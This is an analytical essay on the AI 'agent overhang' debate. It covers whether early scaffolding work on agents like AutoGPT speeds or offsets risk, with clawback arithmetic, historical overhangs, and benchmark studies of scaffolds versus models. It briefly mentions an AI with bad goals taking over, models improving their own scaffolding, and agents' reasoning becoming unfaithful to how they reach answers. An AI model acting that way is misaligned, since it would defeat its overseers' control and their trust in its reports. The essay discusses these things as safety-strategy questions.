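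The solution is C = C₀e^(kt), where C₀ is the starting level. If a discovery multiplies capability by m, AI reaches every later level sooner by ln(m)/k. For example, if capability doubles every year, a discovery that raises it by 10% makes every later milestone arrive about 50 days sooner, whether it was due next year or in twenty years. Shah concluded that there was nothing to gain from thinking about compounding. To find how much a discovery shortens the timeline, one can estimate how long everyone else would have taken to make the same progress.

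The example with money works the same way. Suppose total investment starts at $100 billion and also grows by 20% a year. An extra $2 billion is a lead of 2%, or about 40 days of growth. Ten years later, the lead has grown to $12.4 billion and the original $100 billion to $619 billion, so the lead is still 2%, or about 40 days.

The commenter from OpenAI agreed about the exponential case but thought compounding might matter if progress were faster than exponential. Even then, compounding would not increase the time a one-off gain saves. As long as the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability, getting from one level to another takes a fixed amount of time, and a jump between them saves exactly that much.

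Shah's reply refutes the claim about compounding but does not help the overhang argument. If every later date moves forward by the same amount, none of the time is recovered later, so c = 0 and the trade loses the whole day. c can be positive only if something other than the current level of capability affects the speed of progress. In the toy example, that was the date investors arrived. If they arrive in a fixed year, perhaps because a better model comes out then, c is 0.8, but if they arrive once agents reach a certain level, c is zero because an extra find brings them a full year sooner.

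Christiano knew the argument that momentum makes early speed-ups grow. He wrote in July that the question was not completely straightforward, but that theory and the previous ten years of AI both pointed strongly towards a clawback. He had not seen anyone properly lay out the alternative. Conjecture's best version of it was about money rather than exponential growth. It argued that a public discovery makes models look more impressive, which attracts customers and investors sooner. This effect corresponds to a large d in the toy example, which Shah's equation does not rule out. Conjecture also objected that finding a model's unused abilities is itself capabilities progress.

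### What happened after other advances

Korzekwa replied to Christiano that faster progress now probably did lead to slower progress later, but that evidence from other technologies gave reasons for caution. He and his colleagues at AI Impacts had compared two simple models.

In one model, a technology follows a trend that depends only on time, and individual advances scatter around it. An unusually large advance puts the technology ahead of the trend for a while but doesn't change the forecast for later years. Slower progress afterward cancels the entire early gain, so c = 1. The other model has no such trend. Advances come at random times and in random sizes, and each builds on the last, so a large one brings every later milestone closer. No later slowdown offsets the gain, so c = 0.

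Korzekwa summarized data on AI and other technologies as showing that a large advance had no effect on the later rate of progress in percentage terms, which fits the model without a clawback. (The sentence before this in his comment seems to say the reverse, probably by a slip.) He called the work "super preliminary". The dataset was small and probably incomplete, and nobody had done rigorous statistics.

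The data also did not cover the case that matters most for agents. Korzekwa thought the most realistic model was one in which advances come from a limited stock and each can be made only once, much as in the toy example. He and his colleagues had not tested this model because they were studying technologies whose progress was not slowing down. Most of these had grown roughly exponentially, and he warned that a technology whose growth was close to levelling off might behave differently. The finding is therefore a reason to doubt that a clawback happens automatically in any technology, but it is weak evidence about a field where the easy improvements are running out.

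Economists have studied a formal version of the same question. Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) compares two ways of adding random shocks to Moore's law, generalized to mean any steady exponential fall in a technology's cost. In the first, costs scatter around a fixed line, so a shock affects only the year it happens. In the second, costs follow a random walk with drift. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so every shock persists and forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look. The paper argues for the random walk, in which a lucky advance keeps its full value on average. This again suggests c = 0. But the costs of many technologies are weak evidence about AI agents, and a random shock is different from a deliberate investment that uses up improvements others would have made.

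There is also some evidence that progress speeds up after a breakthrough. Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (February 2022) gives the example of nuclear weapons. In under ten years, they went from large 25-kiloton devices to 15-kiloton artillery shells and large 25-megaton devices. Korzekwa suggested that the first version of a technology leaves many simple improvements undone, and that people learn how to improve it much faster once it is in use.

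Early agents that worked like this would make new improvements possible as well as use up available ones. If the extra find in the toy example doubled the rate of progress during the two slow years, the search would end after three years instead of 3.6, and c would fall to 0.4, even if investors did not react. Korzekwa had not checked rigorously how widely the pattern held, and computer hardware is a clear exception, since its progress stayed smooth through major changes in the underlying technology. He also accepted a reader's objection that his examples came largely from a study of sudden advances, so they may not represent technologies that develop gradually.

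### Looking for overhangs elsewhere

The toy example depends on a surge as well as a clawback. In a December 2023 AI Impacts study, Jeffrey Heninger looked for surges in other technologies and found no good example of an overhang after a halt. He used the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly record a technology's cost and output over time, and 21 case studies from an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden progress. He searched for a clear trend that stopped and then rose rapidly back to where it would have been without the halt. When he found one, he checked whether something external had caused the halt and whether better inputs, such as engines or materials, had driven the recovery. He also looked for technologies that a government had banned and later allowed again.

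The land speed record came closest to an overhang, because an important input kept improving while the record stood still. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during the Second World War, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. The record then rose quickly before stalling again. Heninger noted that few people put much money into the record, and that someone might have built a jet-powered car earlier if it had mattered more.

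The graph for fibre-optic cables looked most like an overhang, because progress followed a trend, stopped, and then rose rapidly back to it. Heninger did not count it as one, because no outside event had held the technology back. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it took longer and brought a bigger improvement. Heninger excluded particle accelerators for the same reason. Their progress also alternated between slow and rapid as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them.

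Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, was a natural test of a ban. General industrial methods improved in those years, and other countries kept making alcohol, so production might have become much cheaper as soon as the ban ended. Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

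He used nuclear power to show that people rarely expect overhangs in other fields. The cost of building American reactors was falling quickly in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. People who want looser rules hope to cut costs by a factor of about ten. If they believed in an overhang, they would extend the old trend to the present and expect costs to fall by a factor of a million.

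One reader suggested warships as an example, since the great powers limited their navies by treaty in the 1920s and 1930s. Heninger found total tonnage figures that seemed to show a surge afterwards in the US Navy, and perhaps in the Italian one, but not in the other great powers' navies. He then consulted a naval history blogger, who convinced him that the figures were unreliable and in places wrong by a factor of ten. He also thought that a navy's size depended mostly on the international situation. The reader still believed that aircraft carriers were a good example, because aircraft had kept improving while countries built few ships.

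Heninger suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare, and most of them do not apply to agents. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. A ban also drives away investors and skilled workers, who may not return. And if the banned technology was a major source of demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly without it. For example, a pause in AI would probably slow progress in AI chips. But nobody had banned agents in 2023, and investors were becoming more excited about them. Companies were also improving language models for chatbots and other products, so the models would get better even if work on agents stopped.

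In this respect, agents resemble cars with jet engines, because both were neglected uses of a technology that others were developing for their own reasons. That makes an overhang more plausible for agents than for AI as a whole after a ban. But far more people could make money from agents than from breaking the land speed record, so a large gap was unlikely to stay open for twenty years.

Agents may also have lagged because several things had to improve at once, such as the model's reliability, memory and ability to use tools. Progress could then be slow at first and sudden later, even if no one had neglected agents. In that case, extra work on scaffolding in 2023 would have done little to speed up agents or prevent the jump.

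Heninger's results also bear on the clawback. If technologies rarely make up the time lost to a delay, they may also keep most of the time gained from an early speed-up, which would put c near zero. The two cases may differ, because a halt can scatter a workforce and a speed-up does not. Still, anyone who expects an overhang to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down should be able to point to technologies that caught up after a delay, and Heninger found only one partial case.

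### GPT-4 in 2012

Christiano's best illustration of the clawback was a thought experiment in which a larger research community trains GPT-4 in 2012, on more but worse computers, and the world ends up safer. Spending would already have been high, so further progress would have depended on a great deal of human labour. AI would also have been using a much larger share of the world's computers, so even if AI systems had begun to improve themselves, there would have been little spare hardware to run more of them. Christiano thought the resulting explosion in capability might have been several times slower. He considered the objection that society became better prepared between 2012 and 2022, but did not think this outweighed the advantages.

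In February 2023, Christiano gave a similar example that allows a rough check on his value of c. He imagined that someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years before OpenAI did, and guessed that the world would then have reached the AI of early 2023 in about 2018, five years ahead of the real date. The lead shrinks from ten years to five, so the later slowdown cancels half of it and c is about 0.5. He later gave the same number for agents, although here the slowdown comes from the difficulty of raising spending on large models. The match is not independent evidence, since he supplied both dates.

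The value of r changes much more between the two periods. Hardly anyone was working on the dangers of advanced AI in 2010, and researchers had no systems like GPT-3 to study. Losing a year then would have mattered little compared with gaining a year in the late 2010s. As more people started useful work, each present day became more valuable and r fell. Christiano thought that faster progress had probably changed from good to bad around the time of GPT-3. Conjecture agreed there had been a turning point but placed it at GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

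Christiano thought he might have put the change too early. He considered it fairly likely that he would later conclude that really good safety work had begun only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks directly. In that case, days in 2023 would have been worth much less than he had assumed, and speeding up that year would have done more good than harm. But he added that if catastrophically risky AI was very close, faster progress in 2023 could be seriously harmful, because there would be little opportunity to make up the lost time.

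## The counterargument that closing the gap is capabilities progress

Conjecture published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* on 15 February 2023, six weeks before AutoGPT appeared. It answered Christiano's defence of RLHF, but its objections apply equally to agents. The company held that anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10% should see faster public progress towards AGI as obviously bad, and that any exception would need an overwhelming case.

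Conjecture called two arguments dangerous. One is that a contribution to AI capabilities matters little if someone else would soon have made it. The other is that researchers should get as much as possible out of existing systems, so that nobody is surprised later. It quoted Christiano for both. It also quoted Shah, who was sceptical of slowing AI down partly because chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, which would make it easier for a future AI system with bad goals to take over.

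### Finding an ability or creating one

Conjecture's main objection was that no clear line separates removing an overhang from discovering a new capability. Suppose a programmer finds a way to stop AutoGPT from getting stuck in loops. The fix uses up part of the overhang, since GPT-4 could have worked this well all along, but it also lets agents finish tasks they could not finish before. Failed attempts do not reduce the overhang. When someone on LessWrong suggested that the early agents had already used up much of it, another user replied that they had used up none, because basically none of them worked.

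Shah didn't see why this was a rebuttal. Christiano had said that new capabilities have one good effect, reducing overhangs, but had never said they had no downsides. The formula cr − 1 already subtracts the full lost day. Someone can accept Conjecture's point and still believe that cr is greater than 1.

The objection is stronger when people use the argument loosely, counting their work as safety work only because they describe it as closing an overhang. Nobody could measure the agent overhang in 2023, so people could describe almost any improvement to an agent as closing it. Conjecture complained that such claims were very hard to pin down.

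### How chain of thought spread

Conjecture's example was prompting a model to reason in a chain of thought. By its account, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game run by a language model, knew the technique for a few years before it spread. AI companies then trained their models to use it, which made them significantly more capable. Conjecture concluded that the delay had "drastically" slowed progress. If so, leaving an overhang alone can delay the arrival of more capable models.

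Shah asked what justified "drastically", and Christiano disputed nearly every step. He thought the technique became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, around the time of PaLM, then Google's most powerful model. He doubted that researchers working on mathematics had got the idea from AI Dungeon, because it was an obvious thing to try and people inside AI companies had discussed it many times. He thought any delay would have almost no effect on AI timelines. He also questioned whether the gain was large, since he believed that neither ChatGPT nor the programming models Codex and AlphaCode relied on this kind of training.

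Conjecture replied that it had heard the AI Dungeon story from several sources, who also said that the idea had been kept from spreading. It cited PaLM as an example of a model trained to reason in steps, and pointed out that outsiders did not know how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT.

Silence about the trick slowed progress much only if the trick already worked well on the models that existed during the quiet years, which would mean there was an overhang. If it needed larger models, there was little unused ability to find. People discovered the trick repeatedly soon after GPT-3's release, which suggests that it was already useful enough for ordinary users to notice and that nobody could have kept it secret for long.

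AI companies now train models to reason at length before they answer, which has become a major source of progress. Conjecture was therefore right that the idea had much more potential than Christiano saw in early 2023. But this kind of training also needed capable models and much more work on reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say how much sooner it would have come if everyone had known the prompt in 2020.

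Another of Christiano's replies matters more for agents. He thought that failing to think of a simple trick was a particularly bad reason for progress to be slow, because researchers would find the trick especially quickly later. The clawback, c, is therefore high for anything a programmer can write in an afternoon, such as BabyAGI's 105 lines of code. It is lower for work with long lead times, such as building and testing thousands of tasks for training an agent.

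### Which abilities are safe with which model

Conjecture also objected that developers have no theory of which abilities are safe in which model. It compared each advance to rolling a die that becomes more likely to land on catastrophe as AI improves. GPT-5 might be safe alone but not when combined with other techniques. A technique that was harmless with GPT-3 might be dangerous with GPT-4, and developers who already knew it would build it into later models from the start.

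This is an objection to the premise that weak agents' failures are survivable. Supporters of that premise could point to AutoGPT's harmless record, but they could not predict which improvement would end that record.

The comparison with a die does not by itself favour waiting, though, because perfecting the scaffolding first and releasing the next model first both take two rolls and end with the same system. In the earlier illustration, GPT-4 reaches 10 with AutoGPT's code and 100 with the best scaffolding, while the next model reaches 20 and 200. Capability goes from 10 to 100 to 200 if programmers perfect the scaffolding first, and from 10 to 20 to 200 if the new model comes first.

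Which route is safer depends on how capable agents must be before they become dangerous. If the threshold is 150, perfecting the scaffolding first lets people study a system at 100 before they meet one at 200. If it is 50, perfecting the scaffolding first causes the disaster with the existing model, whereas the other route would have kept agents at 20 until someone found the better scaffolding. Conjecture argued that nobody knew which case was true.

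*In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, a little-noticed reply from April 2023, defended early work by analogy with nuclear weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann helped design the first ones and later promoted deterrence through mutually assured destruction. According to the reply, his early work on primitive weapons contributed significantly to global stability. The analogy is weak because deterrence works between governments that control their weapons, whereas Conjecture was worried about systems that their makers could not control.

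### Slowing the models instead of building the agents

*The Agency Overhang*, an essay from April 2023, agrees that there is a dangerous gap but recommends dealing with it differently. It defines agency as the ability to make and carry out complex plans, such as running a software company. GPT-4 was already superhuman in some respects but bad at plans with many steps. The essay warns that new training methods or better scaffolding could change this within weeks or months, and that people might underestimate how fast it could happen.

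The essay gives two reasons to worry about scaffolding in particular. First, programmers were writing scaffolding to work with any model, so a company could test a new model alone and find it safe, and users could then plug it into a powerful scaffold. Second, a model that was very good at programming might keep improving its own scaffolding without the expensive computers needed to train a new model. People were already trying this with AutoGPT, but according to the essay, little was likely to come of it yet because human programmers were still far better.

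The essay's remedy is to stop training more powerful models. Researchers would study agents built on weaker models such as GPT-3, with strict security and tools for examining the models' internals. They would move on to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only if they showed that they understood how the weaker agents' goals formed and changed. They would not publish results about what agents could do, and AI companies would prevent customers from training models to work better inside scaffolds. The essay says twice that nobody should rush to build agents in order to reduce the overhang.

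Much of this is compatible with the overhang argument. Like Zvi, the essay argues that people should learn from weak agents before strong ones exist. Its main recommendation is also close to Christiano's advice to slow down beyond GPT-4 if existing models were already powerful enough. If the models stop improving, the gap between models and agents stops growing, whether or not the agents improve.

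But the essay rejects more than the public form of the argument. Zvi wanted ordinary users to encounter weak agents so they would learn to set spending limits and the press would report the failures. If agents stay in a secure laboratory, only the people who work there learn from them. Keeping improvements secret also leaves other programmers just as many easy gains to find, so there is no clawback. If companies keep training larger models, secrecy lets the overhang grow, which is what Zvi and Christiano feared. The policy therefore depends on a halt to training, but Zvi meant his Plan B for a world in which people would not hold back.

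The essay was probably too pessimistic about GPT-4. It argued that making models of that strength more agentic was already dangerous, but people now use agents built on far stronger models every day, and no catastrophe has followed. In 2023 it was still safe enough to experiment in public.

*LLMs as a Planning Overhang* (July 2024) raises the opposite possibility for agents. If influential AI systems with their own goals are coming eventually, it might be better to speed up research on them and slow down language models that serve as planning tools, so that the agents arrive before they have excellent planners to use. The same reasoning makes some safety work look less useful, because understanding a tool better can also make it work better for a future agent.

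The two essays agree about slowing language models but disagree about agents. *The Agency Overhang* assumes that people can hold agents back while studying them, whereas *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* assumes that powerful agents will arrive and discusses when they should.

### When closing an overhang is clearly good

In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the OpenAI employee who proposed the imaginary button thought that closing an overhang was obviously good only if someone would almost certainly close it anyway and closing it early would not affect later capabilities.

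The commenter's two extreme cases show why inevitability is not enough. If the overhang is the last obstacle to AGI, closing it may be inevitable, but closing it early still brings AGI forward by the same amount of time. The button, by contrast, meets both conditions by design.

Even pressing the button is safe only if people can survive the systems it produces early. If AGI is ten years away and the systems due in year five could already help someone cause a disaster, pressing the button would bring that danger forward by five years without changing the date of AGI. The conditions do not cover dangers that arise before AGI, so Conjecture's objection about not knowing what is safe still applies.

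In 2023, it was very likely that someone would eventually close the agent overhang, but early work still affected later progress. AutoGPT drew attention, and anyone could learn from its public code and build on it. Better agents were probably not the only thing missing for AGI, but nobody could rule out that they were.

The commenter concluded that people who are not certain of the conditions should not try to close the overhang. Someone replied that this amounted to never doing anything with a bad effect, however many good effects it had, and asked why a person who believed that had joined OpenAI. The commenter dropped that claim for a weaker one, that the benefit of closing an overhang is usually much smaller than the harm from losing time.

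The retreat was justified, because the conditions describe when closing an overhang is *obviously* good, and closing one can still do more good than harm when they only partly hold. In the toy example with ten improvements, the early find was worthwhile even if it brought investors in a few months earlier, as long as a day later on was worth two days now.

### What others would have built anyway

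Conjecture distrusted claims that someone else would soon have made the same advance. Few researchers worked at the frontier of AI, and before ChatGPT they faced little market pressure, so good ideas could go unused. What seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to others. Conjecture also warned that if every safety researcher dismissed their own contribution as small, they would quickly add up. It thought that even the dominance of large language models had not been inevitable. If GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not drawn so much attention to scaling, the field might have developed symbolic systems or combinations of small models instead.

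Shah pointed out that this argument could never justify working on capabilities for their own sake, because it claims only that the harm is small. Christiano estimated how small by multiplying three numbers:

- *A*, the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which he put at 1–10%.
- *B*, how much their safety work speeds up capabilities, compared with working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
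- *C*, how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He used 10.

The product, *A* × *B* × *C*, is between 0.01 and 0.1, so the side effects offset 1–10% of the value of the safety work. After further corrections, Christiano's own estimate was about 1%. One correction reflected his view that research accounts for less than 30% of what shortens AI timelines, with the rest coming from things like better chips and experience with products.

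Christiano thought the main disagreement was about *B*, which other people in AI safety seemed to put at about 1, or even 10 for good alignment work. With *B* at 1, the harm rises to 10–100% of the benefit. When researchers improve agents to study them, their work is very close to direct capabilities work, so *B* is probably near 1 for them. His reassuring figure was for safety research as a whole and does not apply to building better agents.

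A commenter on his July post thought that the first question about any work on agents should be what people would have tried anyway. For example, before a company releases a model, its testers could carefully imitate ChaosGPT in a controlled setting. If users are going to build a ChaosGPT soon after the release, testing one first is a clear improvement, even if everything else in the overhang argument is wrong. Building a better ChaosGPT than users would have tried, or doing so much sooner, is probably a bad idea.

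The commenter admitted that nobody knows in advance what others will try. The reasoning can also go wrong if every company builds a dangerous agent only because it expects its competitors to do so. Somebody was going to make ChaosGPT whatever the companies did, so that problem did not apply to it.

For ordinary improvements to agents, this argument applies to the benefit as well as the harm. If other programmers would have found the same improvement in three months, publishing it now brings progress forward by at most three months and closes that part of the gap only three months early. This makes the net effect smaller but doesn't change whether it is good or bad. Testing is different because a company can learn from it before release about something that users would otherwise have discovered afterwards.

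### Know-how that carries over to stronger models

Another reader of Christiano's July post objected that practice with weak agents makes people better at building strong ones. Early investment reduces the agency overhang, but it also lets developers make full use of a more powerful model when it arrives. If they invest less now, they will need more time to get agents working later. The reader added that better models would help developers learn faster, which would make up some of that time.

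The overhang argument already includes part of this effect, because early work can only use up easy improvements if they stay useful. If scaffolding written for GPT-4 did not work with later models, developers would have to start again, and the early work would not reduce later gains. Know-how is an additional downside only when it leads to improvements that people would not otherwise have found by then, or encourages them to invest sooner.

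Closing the gap can also remove a useful delay. If nobody has good scaffolding when a powerful model comes out, people may have some months to study the model before anyone turns it into a capable agent. If the scaffolding is ready, they may have only days. Supporters of early agents would reply that the delay ends in a larger jump in capabilities, and that people may not use the time well.

Scaffolding probably carries over to new models more reliably than safety knowledge does, because programmers can connect a new model to existing code with little effort. *The Agency Overhang* predicts that understanding how goals form will be far easier in a moderately intelligent agent than in a very intelligent one. Lessons from weak agents may therefore be incomplete when people need them most.

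In a discussion of OpenAI's reasons for moving quickly, one critic compared published progress in AI to fissile material left lying around until someone assembles it into something dangerous. An opponent agreed that slower progress would be safer, but thought that individuals who stopped working on AI would hardly slow it and would leave the overhang to somebody else, whereas regulation would slow everyone.

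### Who has to prove their case

Conjecture wanted a higher standard of proof for arguments for advancing capabilities. It argued that people sometimes have good reasons to steal, but others rightly demand strong evidence before accepting such a reason. Investors, journals and the public reward progress in capabilities, so people will find arguments for it more easily than arguments for caution. A single group can also act without anyone else's agreement.

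Shah accepted this about the wider world but not about safety researchers. He could find little work addressed to them on arguments for speeding up AI beyond a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one other short post. Arguments for slowing down had received far more attention. He also said that the incentives Conjecture described did not match his experience at DeepMind or at CHAI, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. Conjecture replied that safety researchers are part of the wider world too, care about status and often work for AI companies. The commenter from OpenAI did feel the pressure, both from money and prestige and from wanting to believe that the danger was small. These personal reports mostly show that the pressure differs between workplaces.

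The point about acting alone is stronger, and it holds even if no one is biased. Suppose ten groups are each deciding whether to release a scaffold that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent one-in-six chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one group releases it is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. If every group demands enough evidence to reduce its own chance of error to one in a hundred, the figure falls to about 10%. But this only helps if no one else might build the scaffold, and in 2023 there were also many programmers who had never heard of the debate and would not apply any such standard.

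Christiano agreed with part of Conjecture's conclusion. He thought OpenAI was probably making the world less safe. He expected Anthropic's work to do more good than harm, but was uneasy about it and would not do it himself. Conjecture asked why he wouldn't if he expected it to turn out well, and argued that a plan that speeds up AI and makes people uneasy should count as bad until someone proves otherwise. Christiano wanted critics to set out their arguments instead of "restating the conclusion louder and with stronger moral language".

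The burden of proof came up again in a later LessWrong discussion about pausing AI. One participant argued that losing time is the first-order effect of faster progress, while a smaller overhang is a second-order effect. The participant accepted that second-order effects are sometimes larger, but said people should assume they are not until someone has examined the particular case. Another participant thought anyone raising the overhang argument should have to show that it matters for the specific proposal under discussion.

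The criticism was about computing power, but it also applies to the arithmetic for agents. The lost day is the first-order effect and cr is the second-order one. Christiano's guesses make the two equal, which is not enough if supporters of early agents have to show that the second is larger. But measurements of c or r for agents would be a better basis for a decision than a rule about who has to prove what.

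The same discussion began with a complaint that appeals to spare computing power were indefensible because progress in AI had itself greatly sped up chip production. Agents could similarly speed up progress in models. In 2023 companies had plenty of other reasons to improve their models, but the more of their income comes from agents, the more a delay in agents would also slow the models and keep the overhang from growing.

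## Whether scaffolding was where the missing ability lay

The argument for early agents assumes that better code around the model could cheaply close much of the gap in ability. AutoGPT's poor results could have come from GPT-4 or from the code around it, and later measurements help separate the two causes.

### What Christiano and Habryka predicted

Christiano and Habryka argued about this in the comments on Christiano's July 2023 post. Christiano expected agents to improve mainly by combining steps that people can follow. The model would write out its reasoning, use tools roughly as a person would, and pass parts of a task to separate model calls. Habryka answered that AutoGPT did not work. He had been looking for tasks where handing out sub-problems beat a good prompt, and had found none that weren't contrived.

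Habryka thought the fastest route to agents was end-to-end training, in which developers put a model in a complicated environment and reward it for completing whole tasks, without prescribing the steps. He guessed that if OpenAI wanted good agents, it would do a lot of reinforcement learning and perhaps add some simple scaffolding that hardly mattered.

Christiano thought end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than that of RLHF. He also offered three forecasts that the two of them could bet on:

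1. The gap between a model's instant answers and its answers with chain of thought, tools or task division would keep growing.
2. There was a 50% chance that dividing tasks among calls that each see only their own part would obviously help about as much as chain of thought.
3. Models trained end to end would still reason in steps that look understandable, break tasks into understandable pieces and use tools through interfaces made for people.

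The second forecast is about what Christiano called "context-hiding" decomposition. In the boot example, one call might check the price of a single pair without access to the rest of the comparison.

Another commenter pointed to Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft decently using GPT-4 and elaborate scaffolding. Because training is expensive, the commenter expected that for many tasks somebody would improvise a passable scaffold before anyone trained a model to do them well. Habryka accepted the example but wondered whether people built such scaffolds mainly because they had no access to the models' training.

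### How the predictions turned out

Christiano was wrong about end-to-end training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, an experiment in which it took a model already trained on text and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, without showing it how to reason. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. Neither score involved an elaborate scaffold, so the gain came from training.

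R1-Zero solved mathematics problems and was not an agent, but companies later trained agents in a similar way. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) attributes the faster progress of agents to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. It predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets and can no longer grow as quickly.

The first forecast was right. Models now do far better on hard problems when they reason at length, and R1-Zero improved partly by learning to write longer chains of thought. Christiano foresaw the value of written reasoning but expected models to learn it by imitating people, whereas much of the later gain came from the training he had discounted.

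His third forecast has mostly held for what agents do with tools. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) analysed thousands of runs by programming agents and found them working much as a programmer would. A simple program sorted their commands by purpose, such as reading, searching or testing, and its labels matched a human reader's on 147 of 150 sampled commands. But Habryka worried that the agents' reasoning would become a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer, and readable commands don't show whether that has happened.

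The 50% forecast is harder to score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared a simple loop, in which one model reasons, acts and looks at the result, with two more structured designs. One of these used separate agents to plan, act and rate the actions. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points on GAIA's medium-difficulty questions. On those questions, the multi-agent design beat the simple loop for Anthropic's models, but not for Google's or OpenAI's. That design also checked its own work, so the gain did not come only from hiding context. Dividing tasks can clearly help a lot, but it has not become a general aid like chain of thought, and a 50% forecast scores equally badly whether or not this counts as success.

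Habryka was right about the main question, since reinforcement learning made a big difference. Checking whether he was also right that scaffolding would hardly matter requires measurements that separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

### The same model in different scaffolds

One way to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's is to keep the model fixed and change the code around it. The 2023 Voyager paper did this with ablations, which means removing one part of a system at a time. Voyager's scaffold had GPT-4 choose the next goal, write a program to achieve it, check the result and save working programs for later. Replacing the chosen goals with random ones made the agent find 93% fewer kinds of item, and removing the self-check made it find 73% fewer. With GPT-4 writing the programs, the agent found 5.7 times as many kinds of item as with GPT-3.5. Switching to the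 weaker model therefore reduced the number by about 82%, a drop similar to those from changing the scaffold.

This supports the commenter who brought it up, though Minecraft is forgiving and the agent received an exact text description of its surroundings. The percentages also can't be added together, because each part depends on the others.

In April 2024, researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, which gives a language model commands for searching, editing and running code. They tested it on SWE-bench, a set of real problems that users had reported in open-source software, where a fix counts only if it passes the project's tests. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the problems with an earlier method that searched for relevant files, showed them to the model and asked for a fix in one go. It solved 12.5% with SWE-agent.

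On a smaller, easier set of problems, the older method solved 2.7%, an agent with an ordinary computer terminal solved 11%, and SWE-agent solved 18%. More than half of the gain came from letting the model act and see the results, and the rest came from commands designed for it. On the full set, a university group multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score by nine with scaffolding code, a year after AutoGPT appeared, which is good evidence that there was an agent overhang. But the model still failed on seven out of eight problems, so this scaffold had not made it a reliable programmer.

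The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Princeton researchers published in 2025, runs the same models in several scaffolds and records the cost. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites leaderboard results in which scores on a small set of SWE-bench problems varied greatly with the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively.

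Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's data on 18 models. After adjusting for price and benchmark difficulty, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did. In the strongest cases, switching scaffolds made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold drop equals about two years of falling prices.

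These gaps overstate how much hidden ability a good scaffold can reveal. Much of the comparison is with one general-purpose scaffold, which may suit the task poorly and so handicap the model. Switching to a normal programming scaffold removes that handicap. Most of the specialised scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, and their designers may have tuned them to it. Supporters of the overhang argument would most like to know how scaffolds have improved over time and how much room is left, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that the data cannot show either.

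Controlled comparisons from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench problems, twice each. The simplest harness did not retry failed steps or recover from errors. The most elaborate one checked each step, checked for loops and could return to an earlier state. Each model's score varied by 8.5 to 13 points across harnesses, while scores within a harness varied by 2.5 to 5 points across models. The variance due to harnesses was 7.8 times the variance due to models.

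Dan and colleagues found that the choice of model affected success more than the choice of scaffold did. They ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and a weaker model, Inkling, in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. GLM-5.3's scores differed by about one point between scaffolds, Kimi K3's by 1.7 points and Inkling's by 7.5. The model explained 2.65% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, and the scaffold explained 0.29%. Most of the rest came from the tasks and from chance.

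Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models and scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues chose closely matched models, so the model could not make much difference, and they made one scaffold poor on purpose. Dan and colleagues compared models of different strength in three scaffolds that all worked well, and most of the scores were above 95%, which left little room for improvement. Neither ratio holds for agents in general, but together they suggest that fixing a bad scaffold helps a lot and that moving from one competent scaffold to another often helps little.

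Scaffolds can also change the cost of running an agent more than the quality of its work. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tested agents on investment-banking tasks in three open-source harnesses. The choice of harness had a modest effect on quality and a large effect on running time, and no harness was best for both models tested. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (fragments of text) per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. A sudden fall in cost would matter for risk because cheaper agents spread faster, but it would not mean that agents had suddenly become more capable.

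### Whether better models need scaffolding more

The overhang argument is strongest if a good scaffold helps a strong model more than a weak one, because the overhang then grows while people wait. In 2023 the blog Planned Obsolescence gave a reason to expect this. Chain of thought helped only models above a certain size, and helped the largest most. The blog compared this to giving a scratchpad to a genius mathematician and to a six-year-old. It also said it would not be surprising if work on scaffolding alone made agents built on models like GPT-4 much more useful five years later.

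The results since then conflict. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* predicted before testing that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. That prediction was wrong, and Anthropic's most capable model in the study gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. But in the comparison by Dan and colleagues, the weakest model was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

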